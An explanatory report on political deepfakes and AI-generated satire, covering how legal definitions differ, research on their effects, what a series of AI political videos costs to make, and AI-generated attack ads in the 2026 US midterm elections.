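# Political deepfakes and AI-generated satire in election campaigns

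## What is a political deepfake, and when is an AI-generated video satire?

A deepfake is a video, image or audio recording made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) so that a real person appears to say or do something they did not. A political deepfake depicts a politician, often an election candidate. AI-generated satire is AI-made content that mocks a real person or policy through exaggeration or parody, even if some viewers don't realise the scene is invented. A video can be both a deepfake and satire. For example, an AI-generated video of a finance minister juggling burning banknotes is a deepfake because it puts the minister's likeness (a recognisable face, body or voice) into a scene that never happened, and it is satire because it ridicules the minister's budget.

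The word "deepfake" combines "deep learning", the branch of AI behind the technique, with "fake". Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), in *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, trace it to November 2017, when a Reddit user posted fabricated sexual material made by swapping faces without consent. Of the 826 peer-reviewed papers they collected, 659 defined the term. About 95% of those treated deepfakes as deceptive, and only 17% included any non-deceptive use (some did both). A language model classified the papers, and the researchers corrected it by hand where its reasoning and its answer disagreed, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall imbalance.

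### Does a deepfake have to deceive?

Lawmakers disagree on whether a video must be intended to deceive to count as a deepfake. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751*, which in 2019 made it a crime to publish certain deepfakes shortly before an election, limited the term to videos made "with the intent to deceive" that appear to show a real person doing something that did not happen. The European Union's AI Act does not require intent. It defines a deepfake as any AI-made or AI-altered image, sound or video that resembles an existing person, place, thing or event and that a viewer or listener could wrongly take to be "authentic or truthful".

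In its guidelines on that definition, the European Commission (2026) sets an objective test based on how close the resemblance is, what message the content carries, where the maker plans to show it, and what the likely audience expects. The maker's intention is irrelevant. If the audience includes children, or adults with little experience of AI, content that would falsely appear authentic to them may count as a deepfake. Under this test, an AI-generated video of someone who resembles a politician giving a speech is a deepfake, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not.

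The choice of test affects how cases are decided. Under the Texas wording, a prosecutor has to prove the maker's intent, and a maker who put a disclaimer in the video (a statement by the sponsor that AI was used) can cite it in defense. Under the European wording, a video sincerely meant as a joke can still be a deepfake. The broad definition, which depends only on whether the person really said or did what the video shows, avoids guesswork about motives and audiences. But it covers both hoaxes and cartoons, so anyone who uses it must also consider how plainly the video shows that it is invented.

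The European Commission defines satirical works as those meant to criticise society, politics, business or public figures with humorous techniques such as irony, mockery or pastiche. A satirical deepfake is still a deepfake, but its maker may disclose the use of AI in a lighter way that does not spoil the work. A work qualifies only if the satire is evident to the people who see it. The style of the content, where it appears and what viewers there expect all affect whether the satire is evident. Ambiguous content does not qualify, and a video that both informs and jokes is treated as informative.

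Researchers who count deepfakes also have trouble separating satire from harmful content. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) used an AI model to sort suspected deepfake images into seven categories by their apparent intent. The "benign" category included satirical political content, while the "defamatory" category included content "mocking or attacking individuals or groups". A joke that mocks a candidate fits both descriptions, so any count of harmful deepfakes depends partly on which category the model assigns.

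### Obvious or hidden, flattering or hostile

*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) sorts AI-generated portrayals into four types, based on whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal promotes or disparages the person. This sorting does not require knowing the maker's intent. A watermark or notice can make the use of AI obvious, but more often a cartoonish or overly glossy look does.

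| | Use of AI is obvious | Use of AI is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Portrayal promotes the person | Soft fake: a candidate's cloned voice sings a song | Auth fake: a candidate authorises an AI-dubbed speech in another language |
| Portrayal runs the person down | Deep roast: two opposition leaders' faces appear in a Bollywood scene about failure | Deep fake: an altered speech contains a controversial statement the speaker never made |

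One study of two countries uses the word "deepfake" only for the hidden and hostile type, which is much narrower than ordinary usage. It does so because fact-checkers and officials in both countries had prepared for a wave of deceptive attacks on candidates but saw few of them. Most of what circulated was something else. The technology reporter Nilesh Christopher told the researchers that AI had ended up with two uses in India, voter outreach and political memes.

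The evidence comes from 55 interviews with 72 people around the 2024 national elections. In Taiwan, the researchers spoke to 35 "defenders", their word for the fact-checkers, journalists, officials and others who track and counter manipulation. In India, they spoke to 37 people, including both defenders and creators. The creators were influencers, political consultants, advertisers and founders of AI companies.

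The Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade viewers and did not think this required fooling anybody. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, described making an image of a candidate "more cartoony" so that viewers would know it was AI-generated. He said people who already understood the story behind the image did not care whether it was real. Making the use of AI obvious also protected the creators. A deceptive portrayal could bring a defamation charge, and Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs an AI studio, began adding a visible watermark after a deepfake of a film actress caused a national outcry. Others feared losing work, including the founder of one social media firm, who said the industry is small and clients would stop hiring them if they learned of anything shady.

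Defenders in Taiwan worried instead about floods of posts that promoted some stories and crowded out others. They said AI had often reworded the posts to look like the work of many people. Many of the posts made no claim that a fact-checker could mark true or false.

These findings explain much about why so many political deepfakes look like jokes, but they have limits. Daepp and colleagues interviewed no creators in Taiwan, so their account of motives there is second-hand. Creators who agree to interviews are also likely to be those with reputations to protect, and the researchers note that fear of legal or reputational harm does little to restrain anonymous accounts or operators abroad. Shrivastav, a practitioner, is confident that an obvious fake still persuades, but nobody in this study measured what viewers thought afterwards.

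### Three kinds of video

"Obvious" and "hidden" are the ends of a scale, and for election videos three positions on it matter most.

One end of the range is the realistic fabrication that its maker wants viewers to believe. An example would be a clip that looks like shaky phone footage of a candidate telling donors at a private dinner that she will abolish the state pension, when she never said it and the dinner never took place.

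The other end is obvious caricature, such as a video of a mayor in a toga playing the violin on a balcony while rubbish trucks burn in the street below. The mayor's face may be perfectly lifelike, but no sensible adult would mistake the scene for news footage.

What might be called a staged quotation falls between a political deepfake and satire. It shows a realistic likeness of a politician speaking their real words in an invented scene. Suppose a senator wrote in a newspaper column that fuel taxes will have to rise, and a video shows him saying that sentence with a smirk in the back of a limousine.

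Staged quotations cause most of the disputes because each side can point to something true. The sponsor can produce the column, while the senator can answer that he never sat in the limousine or smirked, and that viewers judge people by tone and expression as much as by words. A similar argument took place in October 2025 over a Republican advertisement that animated a printed remark by Senator Chuck Schumer. The sponsor said the words were Schumer's own. Hany Farid, a specialist in manipulated media, replied in WUFT's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025) that the sponsor could simply have laid the quotation over a photograph.

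The usual tests are hard to apply to an AI-generated video that shows a politician speaking an accurate quotation. A fact-checker who looks only at the words will find nothing to correct, but viewers may wrongly believe that a recording of the moment exists. If the sponsor adds a small disclaimer, intent to deceive becomes hard to prove, and whether the use of AI is "obvious" depends on whether viewers notice the disclaimer on a phone. The video also does not clearly count as satire, since the only exaggeration may be a facial expression. It would probably be a deepfake under the European approach, without the lighter treatment for evident satire, but it might not be one under the Texas approach.

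A deepfake presented as a joke can still harm its target. In *Just Joking!*, a 2021 report for the human rights organisation WITNESS, Henry Ajder and Joshua Glick found potent satire and activism among deepfakes. They also found people who used comedy as "both a sword and a shield", attacking marginalised groups and then claiming to be joking to escape blame.

Better technology blurs the scale further. In *How Sora 2 Mainstreams the Collapse Between Irony and Information*, anlen and Cizek argue that satire depends on an audience that already knows what is real. Early AI video had rubbery movements and uncanny faces that showed it was invented. Sora 2, a video generator that OpenAI released in September 2025, removed most of those signs, so viewers now have to rely on the absurdity of the scene. But real footage can be absurd too. In March 2025, a person in a Pikachu costume was filmed running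 past riot police at a protest in Turkey, and AI-made versions of the video followed. The column argues from examples and doesn't measure how often viewers misjudge videos, but the Pikachu case shows that an absurd scene is a weak guarantee that viewers will recognize a fake.

### From the Obama demonstration to the Harris parody

The first political deepfake to reach a mass audience was made to warn people about deepfakes. In April 2018, the news site BuzzFeed and the actor and director Jordan Peele released a one-minute video in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump with an obscenity. Peele supplied the voice. The video had more than 4.8 million views by that September, according to Fortune's *How Faking Videos Became Easy* (2018). *Jordan Peele's fake news PSA with Barack Obama*, from the film museum ACMI, lists the tools as ordinary effects software and a face-swapping program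 called FakeApp, and notes that the clip ends by urging viewers to be critical of what they see online. BuzzFeed told Bustle that rendering took 56 hours. Because Peele did not intend to deceive anyone, the video would fall outside the Texas definition of a deepfake.

Five years later, in April 2023, the Republican National Committee released a 30-second advertisement about an imagined second term for President Joe Biden, on the day he announced his re-election campaign. It showed San Francisco under lockdown and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, with invented news reports. Michigan Public (2023) reported that a small disclaimer in the corner read "Built with AI imagery". The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, called it the first national campaign advertisement to consist entirely of AI-generated images. The advertisement relied mainly on fabricated events and hardly at all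 on fabricated speech by Biden, so it fits the European definition, which covers events and places, better than one that requires a real person. Bloomberg Government's *AI Is Making Politics Easier, Cheaper and a Lot More Dangerous* (2023) singled out its combination of plainly fictional scenarios and realistic pictures. Within days Representative Yvette Clarke, a Democrat from New York, introduced a bill to require disclosure.

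In January 2024, an automated phone call in a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. The call used no video, but it was meant to be taken as real. The political consultant behind it later admitted his role.

In July, days after Kamala Harris replaced Biden in the presidential race, the YouTube creator Christopher Kohls posted a mock campaign advertisement. He combined real footage of Harris with an AI clone of her voice, which described her as "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls called the video a parody in its title. Elon Musk, the owner of the social network X, then shared it without that title, and the post drew more than 100 million views.

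The video was the same in both posts, but the title on Kohls's channel identified it as a parody, while viewers of Musk's post had to work that out from the script. Whether satire is "evident" therefore depends on where the video appears and who sees it. The European Commission would not hold makers responsible for resharing beyond the audience they could reasonably foresee. That seems fair to makers, but it doesn't help later viewers. The Harris parody led to new laws in California, and then to lawsuits challenging them.

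### How researchers measure an effect

Researchers use survey experiments to test whether a video changes people's minds. View counts don't measure this, and people who choose to watch an attack on a candidate often disliked the candidate already. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to see different material and then ask everyone the same questions. One group might watch a deepfake of a politician, while a control group watches an unrelated clip. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike in age, party and everything else, apart from small accidental differences. If their answers differ by more than such accidents can explain, the material is the likely cause.

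The measured effect of a deepfake depends as much on what it is compared with as on the video itself. Comparing it with an unrelated clip measures the effect of the whole message, while comparing it with a written version of the same false claim measures only what the moving image adds, which is often much less.

One of the two main units researchers use to report results is the percentage point, which is the difference between two percentages. If 40% of the control group believe a claim and 42% of the deepfake group do, the effect is two percentage points, although the number of believers is 5% higher. With 1,000 people in each group, chance can easily produce a gap of up to about four points, so researchers could not distinguish a two-point effect from no effect in a study of that size.

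When people answer on a scale, such as rating a politician from 0 to 100, researchers often report a video's effect in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely the answers spread around the average. If it is 25 points and a video lowers the average rating by 5 points, the effect is 5 divided by 25, or 0.2 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move a person from the middle of the group to below about 58% of the people who had not seen the video. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare studies that used different questions.

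These studies measure how a video affects people who watch it at a researcher's request, usually within minutes of viewing. Voters on their phones can scroll past the video, and they have weeks to forget it before voting.

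## How is a series of short AI-generated videos made, and what does it cost?

The one-minute Obama deepfake of 2018 took more than two days to render and needed an actor's voice. By late 2026, a video model (an AI system that turns a written description into video) could produce a minute of footage with speech and sound for about $4. A series consists of several short videos that share characters, style and message and are released one after another. People still have to write the scripts, choose the footage and check the results, and a sponsor who wants to be sure that voters see the videos also has to pay for distribution.

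### How a video model makes a clip

Most recent video models use a method called diffusion. Developers collect a huge number of captioned clips and add random noise to them, like the static on an old television. They train a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, to estimate the noise in each clip using its caption. Whenever the estimate is off, the training procedure changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Eventually the network can remove the noise from clips that were not in its training data.

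To make a video, the model starts from noise and removes a little of it at a time, often over dozens of steps. A separate component turns the user's text into numbers, which guide each step towards a picture that fits the description. Most models work on a compressed version of the video to save computing power and expand it into full frames at the end. Many newer ones generate the soundtrack along with the picture, which helps match speech to lip movements. Because the starting noise is random, the same description produces a different clip every time.

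Users can also supply reference images, such as a picture of a character or a room. The model turns these into numbers too, and uses them to make the result resemble that particular face or place. Text alone is less specific, since "a grey-haired senator in a dark suit" fits thousands of men. Developers publish few details about their newest commercial models, so some may work differently.

Clips used to be short mainly because longer ones need much more computation. For movement to look continuous, the model has to work on all the frames together. It divides the video into small patches and, in the simplest design, compares every patch with every other. If one second of video contains 5,000 patches, an 8-second clip has 40,000 patches and needs 1.6 billion comparisons. A 30-second clip has 150,000 patches and needs 22.5 billion comparisons, about 14 times as many for a video less than four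 times as long.

Developers have since found shortcuts, and the limits on clip length have risen quickly. In August 2026, Google's Veo 3.1 still stopped at 8 seconds, according to *AI Video Model Pricing (Aug 2026)* (2026), a comparison by invideo, which sells access to many models. By November, gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) put the standard length at 15 to 30 seconds. In Google's announcement, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, Nangia (2026) said the company's newest video model at the time made 15-second clips.

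Creators who wanted a longer scene had to ask the model to continue an existing clip. Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control*, an announcement from August 2026, says earlier models used only the final second of that clip. If a character had turned away from the camera by then, the model had to generate a face without a reference. The version Google released that month could use the previous 10 seconds, but TechRepublic's *Google Upgrades Gemini AI Video* notes that it still built long videos in steps rather than in one pass. Small errors can carry over from each step to the next.

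Keeping a character consistent across separate clips was harder, because each clip began from fresh noise. A character described only in words came out as a slightly different person in every shot, which ruins a series that depends on viewers recognising its cast. Reference images have done the most to fix this. Google's current model accepts up to six, and Vidu Q4, a Chinese model released in October 2026, accepts fifteen, according to *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了*, an article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体).

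Google says its model keeps faces and clothing steady when the camera angle changes, according to AiSeek's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash extends video generation to 15 seconds* (2026). DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, a Chinese comparison of four other leading models published in November 2026, reports continuing complaints from creators that a lead character's face changes from one shot to the next. Viewers would probably notice this more in a political series than in an ordinary advertisement, because they know the president's face but not an invented shopkeeper's.

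### From script to finished episode

A series begins with a premise and scripts. Language models can draft a script in seconds for almost nothing, but the draft may not be funny. PJ Accetturo, who runs the AI advertising studio Genre.ai, told Wrapbook, a payroll company for film productions, that AI still could not do comedy and that in many ways its writing had not improved in two years. That is one practitioner's opinion, and newer models have come out since the interview. Political satire also needs someone who knows the politician's record well enough to pick a target that viewers will recognise. For a staged quotation, someone has to find the politician's real words and check them against the original.

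The makers then choose the recurring characters, the locations and the look. They do most of this once, so it is a set-up cost spread over all the episodes. In March 2026, Google charged only 2 to 24 cents per image, depending on the model and the size, but choosing among the images takes time. Late changes are expensive. Accetturo said his studio charges extra when a client wants a different character near the end, because it has to regenerate every scene in which the character appears.

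AI has cut the cost of making the clips more than any other production cost. A scene with a flying pirate ship used to require sets, crews and visual effects, but a video model can generate one as easily as a scene in a kitchen. Much of the remaining work is looking through the generated clips, which a person has to do to discard the ones where a hand melts, a sign turns to gibberish or the politician's smile looks wrong.

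Voices and music now cost almost nothing. On the same Google price list, a complete song cost 8 cents and speech from one of Google's conversational models cost about 2 cents a minute. Video models that also generate sound often make a separate voice recording unnecessary. Directing the performance is harder to automate. The same line can sound sarcastic, weary or threatening, and in a 60-second video about a real person, the tone may convey most of the message.

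Editing is changing fastest. In 2026, general-purpose AI agents, which carry out long tasks by operating other software, began to handle every step of making a video. DoNews' *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (2026) describes an experiment in which the creator Nate Herk gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a single open-ended instruction to make a YouTube video about its own release. The agent researched and wrote the script, narrated it in a cloned voice, added an AI presenter and music, and edited the footage into a video that was ready to publish. The article also mentions a start-up's promotional video, which another AI model assembled for $2.

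These examples weaken the claim that editing needs a person, at least for explainers and product videos. They are weaker evidence about satire of a real politician, where a small mistake can turn a joke into a false accusation. Accetturo's studio usually puts five people on a project: a writer, a director, a cinematographer, an animator and an editor. He said of hiring that taste, unlike tools, cannot be taught. He expected a writer and a creative director to be enough within two years.

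Once an episode exists, extra versions cost little. A maker can change just the ending, setting or language, whereas a conventional production would have to bring back the cast. Accetturo mentioned six endings and six openings for one advertisement, and he predicted that within three years social media companies would produce thousands of variations a day themselves. But a campaign is responsible for every version it releases. If it publishes a video in Spanish, Vietnamese and Tagalog, it needs someone who can tell whether the joke still works in each language and whether the translation added an unapproved claim.

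### A worked example

The cost of one episode has three parts:

**Cost per episode = (finished seconds × seconds generated per second used × price per second) + labour + (shared set-up cost ÷ number of episodes)**

The second term in the first bracket is the number of seconds a maker generates for every second that ends up in the video, similar to a conventional film crew's "shooting ratio". This ratio matters because retries add to the cost. invideo notes that a usable clip costs the advertised price multiplied by the number of attempts.

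Suppose a small team makes ten 60-second episodes. It generates 8 seconds of video for every second it uses, at $0.30 per generated second. It also spends 20 hours on each episode at $50 an hour, and pays $2,000 at the start to design the characters and the style. With these illustrative figures, which don't describe a real series, each episode costs $1,344, including its share of the design cost.

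That price is now too high. TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), which draws on Google's pages, puts the price at about $0.07 a second for standard high-definition video (720p) with sound. The table shows the cost of the same episode at both prices.

| Part of the cost | At $0.30 a second | At $0.07 a second |
|---|---|---|
| Generated video (60 × 8 = 480 seconds) | $144.00 | $33.60 |
| Labour (20 hours at $50) | $1,000.00 | $1,000.00 |
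| Share of set-up ($2,000 ÷ 10) | $200.00 | $200.00 |
| **Total per episode** | **$1,344.00** | **$1,233.60** |
| Labour as a share of the total | 74% | 81% |

Cutting the price of video by more than three quarters lowers the total by only 8%, and an episode would still cost $1,200 if video were free.

Labour would still cost much more than video generation if the creator generated more footage or used a sharper format. Generating 30 seconds of video for every second used, instead of 8, would cost $126 an episode, about an eighth of the labour bill. With the ratio kept at 8, 1080p video from the same Google model would cost $0.104 a second, or about $50 an episode. For the 480 seconds of generated video to cost as much as the 20 hours of work, the price would have to reach about $2.08 a second. The most expensive model in invideo's August comparison cost $0.70 a second.

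The number of hours worked affects the cost much more. A volunteer who does not count their own time pays $233.60 an episode, mostly for set-up. If an AI agent took over 15 of the 20 hours, the cost would fall to about $484 plus the cost of the agent. The formula also leaves out legal review. Two hours with a lawyer at $400 an hour would add $800, about 24 times the cost of the video itself.

The cost per episode falls as a series gets longer, because the $2,000 set-up cost is spread over more episodes. A single video costs $3,033.60, while each episode in a series of fifty costs $1,073.60. Makers therefore have a financial reason to build a series around recurring characters instead of starting afresh each time. Another language version might need two hours of checking and a new set of clips, which would cost about $134.

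### Falling prices

The cost of generating video has dropped quickly, as Google's prices show. In early 2025, Veo 2 made silent clips for $0.50 a second, which eWeek's *Google Veo 2’s Steep Price* calculated as $30 a minute. Veo 3 added sound and started at $0.75 a second, but Google later cut that to $0.40, according to Neowin's *Google Veo 3 and Veo 3 Fast models get a price cut*. Google Cloud then offered the first Gemini Omni Flash at $0.10 a second in mid-2026, and the November version cost $0.07.

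These are different models, so the price series partly reflects a switch to more economical designs. Google was still charging $0.40 a second for Veo 3.1 in August 2026. The cheaper models are not obviously worse. DoNews reported that Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash topped two public rankings on its release. Later that month the Chinese company Sand.ai released MAGI-2, which makes 30-second clips in 1080p with sound for 0.5 yuan a second, also about $0.07. It took first place in a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to *Sand.ai发布MAGI-2，1080P每秒0.5元* (2026), a report from the Chinese business news outlet Jiemian (界面).

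In the worked example, the full price drop from $0.50 to $0.07 saves $206 an episode, which is the cost of about four hours' work. Longer clips and more consistent characters have probably saved more, because people spend less time joining short fragments and searching for shots in which the face is right.

Relying on cheap access to a supplier's model is also risky for a series planned over a long campaign, because the supplier can withdraw or replace the model at any time. OpenAI's developer page *Sora 2* records that the company shut down developers' access to the video generator on September 24, 2026, less than six weeks before the US midterm elections, and offered no direct replacement. Sora 2 had made AI video popular a year earlier, and a team that had built its cast with it would have had to rebuild the cast elsewhere.

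### What professionals charge

The best-known cheap advertisement is one Accetturo made with AI for the prediction market Kalshi, which ran it during the NBA Finals in June 2025. It showed a cowboy, beer-drinking aliens and people swimming in eggs. Wrapbook's interviewer said it cost $2,000 and took Accetturo two days to make, while other advertisements in the same broadcast cost $400,000 to $500,000 to produce. The $2,000 figure is close to the worked example, which suggests that the example's inputs are at least plausible for one skilled person working fast.

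Clients normally pay far more than the episode in the table cost. Accetturo said his studio rarely charges more than $100,000, though some advertisements cost that much or more. A price of $100,000 is around 80 times the cost of that episode. Larger companies used to try to do comparable work for about $700,000. Accetturo said making something specific is hard, even though making anything at all is easier than ever. Clients are paying for five specialists, rounds of revisions and a result that fits the brand and doesn't look like AI.

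Accetturo sells AI advertisements, so his comparison with conventional studios deserves some caution. He is more convincing about a failed restaurant commercial that his studio made with AI. It cut back and forth between several actors in one room, and the model could not keep the room consistent or produce good performances. He concluded that it would have been better to film in a real diner for about $40,000. He says current models are far better and can make almost anything a crew can film. Still, AI saves the most where filming would be hardest, as with a mayor in a toga above burning rubbish trucks, a scene that would need costumes, stunt crews and permits. It saves less on a candidate talking in a kitchen, which can be filmed in an afternoon with one camera.

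Campaign professionals describe savings of very different sizes. Julie Sweet of the American Association of Political Consultants told NOTUS in autumn 2025 that AI appeals to small campaigns that lack "a $200,000 production budget" but still need many digital advertisements. The National Republican Senatorial Committee, which had begun making AI advertisements, claimed only that AI "can save thousands of dollars and hours, if not days, of work", and added that good content still takes talented operatives. Both statements can be true because the savings depend on what AI replaces. Many attack advertisements consist of photographs, news clips and a narrator, and were never expensive. AI saves a lot of money only if the alternative was an elaborate shoot. A campaign that could never have afforded the shoot saves nothing, but it can now make a kind of video that it could not make before.

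Political satirists who make deepfakes also usually avoid paying for stars and story rights, one of the largest expenses in entertainment. For *TV and movies are so expensive to produce*, Lake (2025) asked former television executives whether AI would lower costs. One of them, Jennifer Turner, blamed high costs partly on attracting stars and buying rights to existing stories. Satirists instead use a famous face and a story already in the news.

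### Does cheap production remove the advantage of money?

By mid-October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had counted 220 US political advertisements made at least partly with AI. Advertisers had spent at least $137 million on them (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). That is an average of about $620,000 per advertisement, roughly 500 times the cost of the episode in the worked example. The average was about $470,000 in an earlier tally (Ridout and Franz, 2026, *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*).

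Production costs can't explain sums like these. Even if the total included production, and each of the 220 advertisements had cost $100,000 to make, about 84% would be left. Nearly all of the money must have gone on airtime and online placement. A few heavily promoted advertisements may account for much of the total, which an average doesn't show. The Kalshi commercial fits this pattern, since a slot in the NBA Finals must have cost far more than the $2,000 spent on production.

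Cheap production changes little about who has the advantage in paid advertising. A campaign that saves $200,000 on a shoot can spend it on airtime, but its richer opponent can do the same. If one side has $5 million for airtime and the other has $50,000, both can now afford a spectacular video, but the first can show it a hundred times as often.

The better argument that AI weakens the power of money is that videos can spread through organic sharing, without anyone paying for placement. The Harris parody reached a huge audience this way, but it did so through a post by the owner of X, and few makers can count on such help. A sponsor who relies on sharing also can't choose the audience. A million views are worth little to a candidate for Congress if most of the viewers live in other districts or already support the candidate.

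The return is uncertain, as an invented example shows. Suppose one video in fifty is a hit with 5 million views, and the others get 2,000 each. The average is about 102,000 views for each $1,234 video. But a team that makes ten episodes has an 82% chance of getting no hits, in which case it will have spent $12,336 on 20,000 views.

A sponsor with more money has better odds. Under the same assumptions, making a hundred episodes costs about $105,000 and gives an 87% chance of at least one hit, which the sponsor can then pay to show to the voters it needs. In practice, a funny writer or a large following raises the chances of every episode, and a series can build an audience as it goes, so the episodes' chances are not independent. A poor campaign might have these advantages even if a rich one does not. But production costs are low for everyone, and the time people spend watching videos does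 not grow with the supply. As more campaigns and supporters make such series, each new video faces more competition for free views.

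## How have candidates, parties and political committees used AI-generated video?

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which candidates, parties and outside groups (organisations that spend on an election but aren't part of a candidate's campaign) bought AI-generated advertisements in large numbers. Most of the best-known ones attacked an opponent, usually by inventing a scene around something the opponent had really said or done, so people often argued about whether the scene was fair.

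### The count in the United States

The most detailed figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project, which found less than $50,000 of spending on such advertisements in the whole 2024 campaign. Its first tally for 2026, at the end of May, listed 33 advertisements (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026). The table also gives its September tally and the October tally that Greenwood reported. The percentages are shares of advertisements, not of spending.

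| Date of count | Ads | Spending | Republican or conservative sponsor | Democratic or liberal sponsor | No AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% | 52% |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 69% |
| October 11 | 220 | Over $137 million | 81% | 12% | 73% |

Staff at the Wesleyan Media Project followed news reports, searched for advertisements with an AI disclaimer, and watched for deepfakes and other AI visuals while cataloguing political advertising. The project said in September that its team confirmed whatever individual coders had flagged (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026). The spending figures are estimates from AdImpact, which tracks advertising.

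Some of the growth comes from better searching. In May, the staff had just begun to check advertisements themselves and relied mainly on news reports and disclaimers. But the practice was clearly spreading too, as 20 of the first 33 advertisements had appeared since the beginning of April.

All three totals are too low because no federal law requires sponsors to disclose their use of AI, and viewers are unlikely to notice that AI produced a two-second shot of a handshake. Michael Franz, a co-director of the project, said his team catches obvious deepfakes but misses subtler uses. As an example of an obvious one, he cited an advertisement in the Maine governor's race that showed a Republican candidate holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back.

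Other cases are harder to identify. The Texas Tribune (2026) examined an advertisement that showed the Republican candidate Wesley Hunt in a polling place and found clues such as blurred signs, an oddly folded flag, slightly unnatural movements and too much polish. Deepfakes of famous people are the easiest to spot, so the list probably exaggerates their share of all AI-generated material in campaign advertising.

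The true share of advertisements without a disclaimer is probably higher than 73%, because searching for disclaimers finds the advertisements that have them but can miss undisclosed ones. In September, undisclosed advertisements made up 69% of the list and 78% of the spending, an average of about $550,000 each, compared with $350,000 for those with a disclaimer.

After the election, Deck (2026) reported a higher total in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, which summarised reporting by Loreben Tuquero for Poynter, a journalism institute. Deck says 90% of the advertisements were Republican-affiliated but doesn't name the organisation that counted them. That share is hard to reconcile with Wesleyan's figures, because about 42 of the 220 advertisements on the October list did not come from Republicans. Even if every later advertisement had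 been Republican, the list would have had to nearly double in a month, to about 420, for the share to reach 90%. The two counts therefore probably differ in method. The $187 million may still be a reasonable estimate, given how fast spending was rising in October.

The $187 million would be a little under 2% of all campaign advertising by AdImpact's estimate and a little under 3% by the Wesleyan Media Project's. In late October AdImpact estimated the total at more than $10 billion, according to Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put it at just over $7 billion.

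### James Talarico's words

James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, was one of the most frequent targets. The videos about him range from nearly exact quotes to complete fabrications.

In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators, published a video of an AI-generated Talarico reading aloud from his old posts on X. Tuquero (2026), in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*, reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact that Talarico had written the posts but had never filmed himself reading them. The video is a nearly pure example of a staged quotation. The committee had animated Chuck Schumer's printed remark in the same way five months earlier.

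In June a conservative nonprofit called Citizens for Sanity went further. Over several days it posted six videos, a series in the full sense, with one target and one running joke about him. On Facebook they collected about 1.4 million impressions, meaning the number of times one of them appeared on a screen. Three of the six show how the group used real material:

| What Talarico had said | What the video showed |
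|---|---|
| The southern border should have a "giant welcome mat out front, and a lock on the door" | He rolls out a welcome mat at the border fence while tattooed men with guns cheer; the lock is missing |
| He loved the transgender children who had come to the State Capitol to speak up for themselves | Dressed like Julie Andrews in *The Sound of Music*, he sings about changing the gender of everyone's children |
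| "Neighbors with a uterus", in a discussion of reproductive issues | Two women discuss a new language called "Talarico" |

The video about language is ordinary satire that makes fun of a phrase Talarico really used. The welcome mat depends on leaving out half a sentence, which Talarico's critics had already done without AI when they quoted him. The song is the most misleading of the three because it gives him a policy he doesn't hold. In an interview that same month, he said he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. Viewers would know that Talarico hadn't really put on the dress and sung, but many could come away believing that he supported the policy in the lyrics.

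Citizens for Sanity did not answer PolitiFact's questions. Talarico's spokesperson, JT Ennis, said his opponents were "distorting James Talarico's likeness with AI" because they could not win on the facts.

Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general and Talarico's Republican opponent, released the best-known video of the race. In it, an AI-generated Talarico sits at a desk and rewrites the Book of Genesis so that God is nonbinary, is not a Christian and creates six genders. He starts with a pen and ends by drawing his own crowned face in crayon across an open Bible. A notice that AI generated "certain video content" appears at the bottom of the screen about 20 seconds in, so viewers who scroll on before then miss it.

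Journalists disagreed about how much of the video was real. Dale Leal writes that it quotes remarks Talarico had made and puts them in an unbelievable setting, while *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) calls the monologue fabricated. Both are partly right, because the opinions about God and gender go back to things Talarico had said, but the mock-biblical wording is a parody that makes him sound as if he were ridiculing scripture. Talarico responded, "They are lying about a candidate in this race," and added that as a state legislator he had tried to ban such videos.

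Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thought the video was a needless risk for Paxton too. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), she said he would probably have done better by "just letting the quotes speak for themselves" than by associating himself with a technology that voters on both sides distrust. Her objection is similar to Hany Farid's objection to the Schumer video, but hers is about tactics.

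Paxton had a practical reason to take the risk. According to the Wesleyan Media Project (2026), he spent almost nothing on advertising between September 8 and 27, apart from about $800,000 in coordination with his party, while outside groups paid for 82.5% of the advertising in a race that took in more than $112 million over those weeks. A candidate with little airtime of his own gains a good deal from a video outrageous enough for national news outlets to describe in detail, although Talarico won the election.

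### Jokes about a record

Other sponsors dramatized a fact about the opponent. The Senate Leadership Fund, a super PAC (an outside group that may raise and spend unlimited sums) that backs Republican Senate candidates, ran a series of deepfakes in which Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia gets beauty treatments. The group invented the scenes but based them on his campaign's reported spending on hair and makeup. It used them to make puns: Ossoff "talks pretty" but has "an ugly record" and "a lot to cover up". Solender (2026) notes in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* that the group did not disclose its use of AI, and that Georgia law did not require it to.

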